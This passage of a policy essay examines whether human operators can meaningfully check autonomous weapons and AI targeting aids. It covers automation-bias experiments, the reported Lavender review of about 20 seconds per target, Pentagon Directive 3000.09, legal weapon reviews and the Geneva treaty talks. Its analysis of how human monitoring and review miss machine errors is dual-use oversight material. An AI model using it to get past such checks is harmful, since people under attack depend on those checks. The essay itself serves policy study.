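of rounds, or about five out of 12. The robot actually disagreed in about six. On the same assumptions, the robot would be right in 68% of the disagreements (0.28 / 0.41), so switching would be sensible. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was to believe this, and nothing in the task could have corrected them.

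Extra time couldn't have helped participants either. They could look at the returning image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so they had only their memory to compare with the robot's answer. An operator who has to approve a target from a blurred picture is in a similar position. The percentages probably don't apply to real operators, because the participants weren't trained for the job and, as Holbrook and colleagues point out, the task doesn't resemble real military targeting.

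### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practiced for five rounds with feedback, then completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

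In most rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn gave each person a single score for their knowledge of AI and their familiarity and experience with it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

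The result is a reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI will make operators more careful. But it doesn't show that the most knowledgeable people made better decisions, because the 16% includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Their part of the curve is also based on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. And participants overall got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when tossing a coin would give 2.5, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

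### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These rates include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, although they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52%. The difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex,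 but the cadets may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. To find out what training does, researchers would have to give it to some people and not others.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But it counted 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about how many easier rounds came with any AI advice at all:

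236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524.

The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice. So the experiment provides useful evidence about cadets following wrong advice but little about how often they reject correct advice.

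### Confidence labels, explanations and practice

In both aircraft experiments, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested advisers, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning it matched the adviser's reliability more closely. But the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets' habit would help them with a real weapon only if the description of it were accurate. The experiments also didn't test scores for individual targets, such as "97% certain", which an operator could misread in other ways.

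According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust in a machine's answer, while the best designs make people check the answer independently. Suppose the Patriot screen had displayed the explanation that the track was descending, heading for the battery and giving no IFF reply. All of this would have been true of the friendly Tornado, yet it might have made the crew more certain that the aircraft was a missile.

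Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But the participants in their own experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Recording the first answer would still let a supervisor see later how often an operator disagreed with the machine and who was right.

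Practice with a reliable machine can make the problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. This effect resembles the approval bias in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiments, where people tended to accept a formal rule as valid.

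In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. If the same happens with weapons, an operator who learned to recognise targets from the software's labels would be a poor independent check on that software.

Attitudes to AI matter too, but people's stated trust in it is weak evidence of how they'll act. Researchers at Lancaster University found that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by its guidance, in a task with real and computer-generated faces. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often said they did not trust a computer's moral judgement. Some of them may still defer to a computer about the shape of a wing, where it seems to have the advantage. Participants in Holbrook's experiments followed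 their robot even though they knew it was fallible.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to Fortune, which had not verified the account, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and at one point listed up to 37,000 people. Lavender recommends targets but does not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. +972 says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

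The original report relied on unnamed intelligence officers. According to the excerpt published by Longreads, one said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

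They reportedly did this knowing that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Ynetnews says the intelligence unit itself estimated this rate by checking a random sample. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and does not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

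The military's account of its rules and the officers' account of their work could both be accurate, since officers under pressure may not do everything a directive requires. One officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors were always pressing for more targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But a commander's choice of confidence level doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. The 20-second figure therefore remains disputed, and it comes from people who say they did the work.

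### What a check on one visible feature can catch

If all the fighters are men, a reviewer who knows nothing about the software can see within seconds that it was wrong to mark a woman. But checking that a target is male can't distinguish a fighter from a male teacher with the same name.

In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The wrong ones target 30 women and 70 civilian men. Reviewers who check only the person's sex catch only the 30 errors involving women. If they approve all 900 correct recommendations, 70 of the 970 they approve are wrong, so the review lowers the error rate from 10% to about 7%.

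The reviewers' record would look excellent because all 30 of their rejections were justified. Extending the same check from 20 seconds to 40 wouldn't reduce the 70, and neither would adding a second reviewer who looked for the same thing. Finding the teacher requires different information, such as a recent photograph of the fighter or a source who knows the family. That information also has to be reliable. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the same faulty data will usually confirm it.

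A commander can measure how well such a review works by planting mistakes, as with the Dutch flight records, provided a safeguard stops anyone from acting on them. If reviewers catch 15 out of 50, their true detection rate probably lies between 19% and 44%. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. If all 50 were women wrongly identified as targets, reviewers who checked only for sex would catch them all but miss every civilian man.

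### A thousand targets in a day

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours, enough to fill a 12-hour shift for 14 people. Commanders who want more targets can therefore assign more reviewers or allow less time for each target.

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military fact sheets and statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI program that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said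 AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but humans will always make the final decision to shoot.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this isn't the time anyone spent reviewing a target. If each target has one reviewer, the average time available is

number of reviewers × hours each one works / number of targets.

The published totals don't include the number of reviewers, and plausible numbers give very different review times per target. Kahn and colleagues mention that an American army corps with Maven and 20 people had earlier matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people shared 1,000 targets and each worked for 12 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of staff time. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours, though neither figure is an estimate for Iran.

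People may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. A radar station or an airbase can be on a list for years, whereas a mobile missile launcher may require a decision within minutes. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, notes that Israel claimed 1,600 Hezbollah targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Lebanon in September 2024 and that the number then dropped to 280, as one would expect if a military begins with a prepared list.

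Early review avoids the rush, but the information may then go out of date. This seems to have happened with the school in Minab, which the United States bombed on the first day of the war.

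## What US policy and the Geneva talks ask of operators

Operators can't solve most of these problems themselves. An army has to decide who tests the software, who trains the people supervising it, and who keeps the target information current. The US Department of Defense assigned such duties in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch pointed out that the directive covers the American armed forces but not the CIA. In Geneva, states are still discussing whether international rules should be binding.

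### Testing before use

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

Engineers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. A drone without a radio link, like those reported in Ukraine, can't get that input, and it can break off only if its software detects the problem.

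The directive requires more testing when the software changes after the first operational tests. It describes a weapon by its operating states and by a state transition matrix, a table of which states can follow which. Testers have to examine each new state, and a change to the table may require them to test the whole weapon again. For a missile battery, the table would show that moving a launcher from standby to ready in automatic mode can lead straight to a launch, which the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown either didn't know or forgot. The directive doesn't require anyone to give operators this table, although they could understand much of it without knowing how to program.

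The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A senior engineering official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds, so an operator who hears that a weapon passed its tests should ask which threshold it met.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to target. A reviewer can recognise one only from a pre-attack record of the intended targets.

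### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless an exception applies. At the second review they must verify, among other things, that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that the training is adequate, and that lawyers have completed their review. A working group that includes engineers, lawyers and the testing office supports the officials, so they too are likely to depend on what specialists tell them.

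Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exception when it protects a base from missiles. But people can be inside the equipment, as they were in the two aircraft that Patriots shot down. A new weapon like Patriot could enter service without senior review, though it would still need testing and a legal review.

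A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Deciding whether a change to an algorithm is substantial takes technical knowledge, because even a new way of breaking ties can invalidate a proof.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) saw the directive as encouragement to build such weapons, because it refined the approval process and did not ban the weapons.

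An operator can at least ask whether a weapon received approval, a waiver or an exception. The directive calls for written documentation when officials decide that an exception applies, and a non-expert could compare the use described in that documentation with the mission.

### Which duties fall on operators

The directive gives most of the work to the people who build, test and buy weapons.

| Duty | Who has it |
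|---|---|
| Test the weapon and verify its software | The military service that develops it, with Pentagon testing officials |
| Build an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on system status and clear steps for switching functions on and off | The military service and its designers |
| Certify that operators have had suitable training | The military service |
| Watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests | The military service, with the engineering and testing offices |
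| Use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval | Regional and other senior commanders |
| Use the weapon with appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | Everyone who authorises, directs or operates it |

The training must teach operators and commanders how the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and where it fails, including when an enemy interferes, but operators have no duty to verify the software. This training requirement is closer to Hawley's view of what Patriot crews must know than to the black-box approach of the Dutch drone study.

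### Whether operators can notice a breach

Before a weapon enters service, the senior reviewers must verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. A strict reviewer could ask for proof that operators notice when the weapon breaks a limit, but the directive doesn't explicitly require it. The required feedback on system status might not reveal a breach either, since a screen could display the battery charge, firing mode and radio link without showing that the weapon has crossed a boundary.

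A simulator test with planted breaches and monitor failures, like the one suggested for the Dutch flight records, could fill this gap. The directive already requires tests under realistic conditions, so the Pentagon could add this one without giving operators access to code.

The directive also requires a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that this monitoring may not always happen. The office questioned ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with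 the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring but aren't binding.

The survey shows that officials close to a project may be unable to say whether it will have any monitoring. It can't show how many autonomous weapons lack monitoring, because it covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and those ten included early-stage projects and tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as target identification.

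### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether weapons under its oversight meet them. Operators can't repeat those tests, so the office's independence matters to them.

In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that it had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cut doesn't prove that the testing of any weapon got worse. But under the directive, this office decides what data the services collect after a weapon is fielded and directs the extra tests for new operating states. If it overlooks a change, operators may not learn that their weapon needed another test.

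In 2026 other organisations took on testing roles. On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, a plan to create a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one office for development testing and a task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own operational test authority. Testers who work closely with combat units may design more realistic tests. But an organisation that wants to deploy a weapon quickly would also help judge whether it is ready.

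### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires an annual review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It doesn't specify who must be able to do the monitoring. The definition would help operators if the Pentagon applied it to them, because outcomes include what the weapon hit. Another provision is meant to prevent companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would make it easier for an operator to trust that the weapon still runs the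 software that passed its tests.

In April 2026 the US military revised its guidance on choosing targets and added a chapter about the future. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be accurate, because the chapter concerns future systems and the official described present ones. If the military adopts such systems, noticing when one breaches its limits will become the operator's main job.

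NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some congressional Democrats fear the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input. Suppliers may also have less say over how the military uses their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wants AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that it clashed with Anthropic when the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If a contract permits every lawful use, the limits on a weapon depend more on the lawyers who decide what is lawful.

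### What a legal reviewer relies on

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon goes to senior officials for development approval, and a completed review before it enters service.

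A lawyer can read a treaty to see whether it bans a type of weapon. Deciding whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians is harder, because the answer depends on how the software performs. A lawyer without software expertise has to rely on the description of the weapon's intended use, its test reports and the engineers who explain them.

Suppose a report for an invented weapon states that it identified 97% of 2,000 test images correctly, which means 60 errors. The lawyer asks for the results by type of terrain:

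| Terrain | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 1,900 | 19 | 1% |
| Town | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The overall figure was correct but useless for judging an attack in a town. The lawyer could find this out without reading code and recommend approval only for open country. That restriction would protect people only if it were included in the operator's instructions, since the operator may never see the review.

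A lawyer can also ask whether the engineers tested on images that the software had not seen in training, whether they included decoys, and what the weapon does when the software's confidence is low. But the engineers also supply the answers, and the lawyer may not recognise a bad one. An independent engineer could help the lawyer judge them. A favourable review doesn't make every later attack lawful, because a commander can use an approved weapon in a disproportionate attack.

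The time available for some reviews is getting shorter. A memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 covers counter-drone weapons, some of which may be autonomous. It provides for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services will share completed reviews and won't repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must sign an explanation when they reject a request, and will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

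Speed matters here because soldiers may die if a defence against drones arrives late. Ten days should be enough to read a good test report, and the period doesn't begin until the lawyer has the necessary information. A lawyer who receives only the 97% figure could therefore argue that the results for towns are still missing. Sharing reviews saves work, but if the first lawyer didn't ask about towns, the other services will inherit the mistake.

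### The text negotiated in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The group of government experts had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's remarks in a United Nations meeting transcript. They agreed on the elements without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had joined the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, which noted that the text was not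 yet public.

The central requirement in the negotiations was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels", it allows for differences between weapons. A crew defending a ship far from civilians may need less control over each attack than someone who sends a drone into a town. But the phrase alone doesn't specify how much control is enough in either case.

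The experts' 2023 report, also a consensus document, was more concrete. It asked states, when necessary, to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and to give operators appropriate training and instructions. A non-expert could read the orders for a mission to check that most of these limits had been set, but not whether the weapon stayed within them.

In early 2026 some participants complained that a new draft lacked previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks. Predictability concerns what operators can expect before launch, traceability concerns whether anyone can reconstruct what the weapon did, and reliability concerns how often it performs as required. Without such wording, the text could require human control but leave the people in control without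 the evidence they need.

### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early the next morning. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

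The conference's president told reporters that the states agreed to "develop" a pact because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

The decision creates no new duties for operators. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. Procedural disagreements kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention's existing rules.

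### The case for a binding treaty

The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots proposed a one-year limit for negotiating a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They feared the technology would otherwise become entrenched in military practice. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine, a country at war, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

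Some of the proposed rules would be hard for outsiders to verify. An inspector can examine a laser to see whether it is built to blind people, but a drone that targets tanks may need only different software to target soldiers, and would look the same. The state that owns the drone could check its software, whereas foreign inspectors would need access that armies rarely give. After an attack, investigators might recover the code from a drone that failed to explode, as Ukrainian officials say they did. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also need a threshold, because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

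Rules about time are easier to test. Under the convention's amended protocol on mines, no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may still work as mines after 120 days. Testers could lay 3,000 practice mines and count those still working after that time. If they found none, they could be about 95% confident that the mines met the limit (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set a maximum search time, which observers could test with a stopwatch and practice weapons.

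Supporters of a binding treaty don't have to show that every rule is easy to verify, because states already forbid attacks on civilians even though investigators often struggle to prove that an attack was deliberate. A treaty could also require states to keep records and share them after a suspected breach, which would give investigators evidence they now lack.

### The case for relying on existing law

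Russia and the United States opposed binding rules at the conference, according to Yeni Şafak, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS. All sides can agree that the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons. Those who consider that law sufficient can point out that it forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so it doesn't depend on a definition of autonomy that new technology may make outdated. States can also change their own policies faster than they can amend a treaty.

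The United States has also promoted voluntary commitments through its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which dozens of other states have endorsed. The declaration calls for armies to train people to understand a system's limitations and guard against automation bias.

With this approach, the state that uses the weapon mostly checks its own compliance. It has the weapon reviews, test reports, orders and any flight logs, and usually doesn't publish them. Independent courts or inspectors with access to these records could make the state's checks credible. In a state with neither, outsiders have little evidence except the damage.

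### Judgement in design, testing and command

Another argument is about when people should exercise judgment, whether or not the rules are binding. The Just Security essay on human judgment places much of that judgment in choices people make before an attack, such as which training data to use and the commander's decision to use the weapon. Directive 3000.09 allows this because it doesn't require last-second approval. The Patriot shootdowns and the experiments on overruling a machine also support this view.

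Early decisions leave documents that survive an explosion, so an auditor could read the test results and check who approved them. But specialists would have to assess the training data, and people who make decisions months in advance can't know when an ambulance will arrive.

Dividing judgement among many people can also leave some risks unchecked. An engineer may assume that nobody will use the weapon in a town, while the commander assumes that the engineer tested it there. Each could truthfully say they had done their job. A written list of assumptions would reveal the mismatch if the commander had to read and sign it before the mission.

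### Advance control directives

The philosopher S. Kate Devitt proposes a document of this kind in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. In an advance control directive, a commander would authorise an autonomous weapon's actions before they happen. She intends it for operations too fast for people to follow and for those so slow that nobody could stay attentive.

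A hypothetical directive might permit attacks on armoured vehicles in one valley between 5 and 7 a.m., forbid any attack within 800 metres of a listed hospital or school, and require the weapon to land if it loses its position. An operator could compare each of these limits with the weapon's settings before launch, but would still need a log, telemetry or a second drone to confirm that the weapon obeyed them.

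The medical comparison also reveals a weakness. When something happens that the document doesn't cover, a doctor can interpret the patient's wishes, but a weapon has only its software. A commander also can't withdraw permission from a weapon that has no receiver, whereas a patient who can still decide can withdraw the document.

The commander can reduce this risk by setting a short time limit. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that civilians will enter an empty valley, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. The chance that civilians have entered is about 10% after two hours (1 − 0.95²) and about 40% after ten hours (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A commander can use this calculation without understanding the weapon's software, but needs someone who knows the valley to estimate the 5%.
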